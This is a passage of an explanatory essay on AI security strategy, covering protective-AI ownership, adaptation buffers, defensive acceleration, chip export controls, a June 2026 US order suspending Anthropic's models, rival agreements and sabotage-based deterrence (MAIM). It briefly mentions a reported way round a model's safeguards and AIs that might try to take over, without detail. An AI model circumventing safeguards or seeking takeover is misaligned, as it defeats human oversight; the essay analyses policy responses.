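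The owner of a protective AI can have a great deal of power without seizing it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations would receive its strongest model first, and so whose software would be protected first. If a country depended on one company's AI to defend its power grid, the company could raise its prices or withdraw the service, and the country would have little time to find a replacement.

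Several people or institutions could share control of the AI, so that no single person could order it to take drastic action. Developers could also train it to refuse illegal orders, although somebody would have to decide which laws it followed. Both measures slow the defence down, which is acceptable when an attack takes weeks but could be fatal if it takes minutes. Owners can reduce the delay by approving routine responses in advance and requiring several people's consent only for unusual ones.

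### Turning a head start into repairs

A defender needs a smaller lead if it uses the time the lead provides to make changes that keep working after others catch up. Bernardi and colleagues call this "adaptation", which means reducing the harm a given capability causes once a given number of people have it. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time available for this work, from when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do until attackers can do it.

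Toner would lengthen the buffer by using better forecasts to start it earlier and limited restrictions on new models to delay its end. For example, if researchers foresee a capability six months before any model has it, and open-weight models have it five months after the first model does, defenders have eleven months. Delaying open releases by six months would give them seventeen.

Toner thought the buffer had already begun in biology. She cited an OpenAI report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing a universal flu vaccine and building factories that can quickly produce large amounts of a new treatment. Governments would have to pay for much of this, and Toner says it would take several ambitious, large-scale projects. She calls her list a sketch because she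 is not an expert in biosecurity.

The best objection is that the buffer may end before defenders finish the work. In Glasswing, models found thousands of flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Defenders can reduce this problem if they hire and train people for repairs before the next head start begins. New capabilities also create new buffers, so some of the work recurs. Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AIs that tried to take over.

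Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. People would deliberately speed up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack. His examples include secure software, air filters, vaccines and tools that help people judge whether information is true. These technologies would not require anyone to trust a central authority, as a Nanny or a singleton would. Where they worked, they would also give the defender a structural advantage.

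The cost is hard to estimate because it covers so many technologies. Many of these technologies also benefit people who do not pay for them. For example, clean air in a railway station protects every passenger, so no single passenger has much reason to fund the filters. Public money or donations would have to cover much of the cost.

Defensive technologies may also arrive too late. AI could produce dangerous new abilities in a year or two, while replacing ventilation in millions of buildings might take decades. To gain time, Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments could require large AI computers to have regular approval from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could together cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. But this would bring back some of the central control that defensive acceleration was meant to avoid.

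### Limits on chips

A defender can also slow its rivals, for example with export controls on chips. Toner calls these controls useless for preventing people from putting eight AI chips in a basement, but thinks they are a much more realistic way to reduce the number of groups that can build clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. They may therefore help preserve a lead at the frontier, but they do not keep older capabilities away from attackers, because they do little to stop someone from running a small model.

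Under export controls on chips, chipmakers lose sales, governments have to catch smugglers, and the restricted country has more reason to develop its own chips. It is hard to judge whether the controls are worth it, partly because their aim is unclear. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what the American controls were supposed to achieve.

Some critics think governments are focusing on the wrong problem. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that as models spread, securing the systems already in use matters more than keeping computing power from adversaries. It expects AI security to look more like preventing fraud than controlling nuclear weapons.

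Controlling nuclear weapons also took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. It argues that this could work only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they matter most for training a frontier model. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer of them.

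### The order of June 2026

Governments can also restrict access to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

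The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases.

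Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that these were around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining restrictions, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what the company had changed. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

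The order shows how quickly a government can act against a closed model, which it could not have done with an open-weight one. But it also took the strongest tool from defenders, in a year when their lead lasted only months. For about two weeks, even the organisations that protect critical infrastructure had to work without Mythos 5, though Anthropic's other models remained available. A defender that depends on a model someone else can switch off therefore needs a second supplier or a defence that works without that model.

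### Agreement between rivals

Two rivals could agree to slow down, which would reduce each one's need to stay ahead. Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Each country would give up part of a possible lead and let others check that it kept its promises.

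Cheating is the main difficulty. A country that secretly continued development could gain the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent. Inspectors can look for the largest data centres, which use enormous amounts of power, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year, so an agreement to stay below such a level would have to cover smaller and smaller projects. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, although developers might get more out of the same computing power by improving their methods.

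Rivals may find it easier to cooperate against attackers that threaten them both. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue organised by Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. Members of both delegations have written about whether their governments could work together to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing AI. The leading country would not have to give up its lead, but the two might have to share information about dangerous capabilities, which could help the one that was behind.

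### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this situation because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

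According to Wildeford's summary in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the proposal assumes that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. Rivals must also notice a dangerous project in time, be able to damage it and be willing to risk war. If they meet these conditions, none of them needs a permanent lead in AI, but each needs enough ability to spy on and sabotage the others to keep its threat credible.

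Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the strike. A country gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

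If an attacker loses 1 unit by striking and another 1,000 if the target retaliates, the prize must be worth about 112 units to justify the strike when it has a 90% chance of success, and 9,010 when the chance is 10%. A country that can be sure of retaliating is therefore fairly safe from attack.

The paper argues that a race to AGI offers no such protection. Waiting is dangerous for the follower whether the leader succeeds and becomes too powerful to retaliate against, or loses control of its AI and harms the follower as well. This is a serious objection to relying on retaliation, but MAIM relies on stopping the project beforehand. The danger of waiting may also help explain why rivals would carry out that threat.

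That willingness also makes MAIM dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. It also expects sabotage to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and be much less stable. Better computer security, which most of the other plans require, would therefore weaken MAIM.

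Researchers at RAND have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since an attempt to dominate the world through AI could count as an act of war. It adds that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little encouragement to do the same with AI. But a government that believed its own project was peaceful would probably see an attack on it as aggression, even if the attacker called it self-defence.

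Frelinger and Mueller suggest preparing to withstand a rival's success instead. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces better able to survive an attack, so neither had as much reason to strike first. In their plan, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient. This would cost money that could otherwise go into faster progress, and it would fail if the first country to reach AGI became unstoppable. Otherwise, a country that could cope with being second for a while would have much less reason to race or to bomb a rival.
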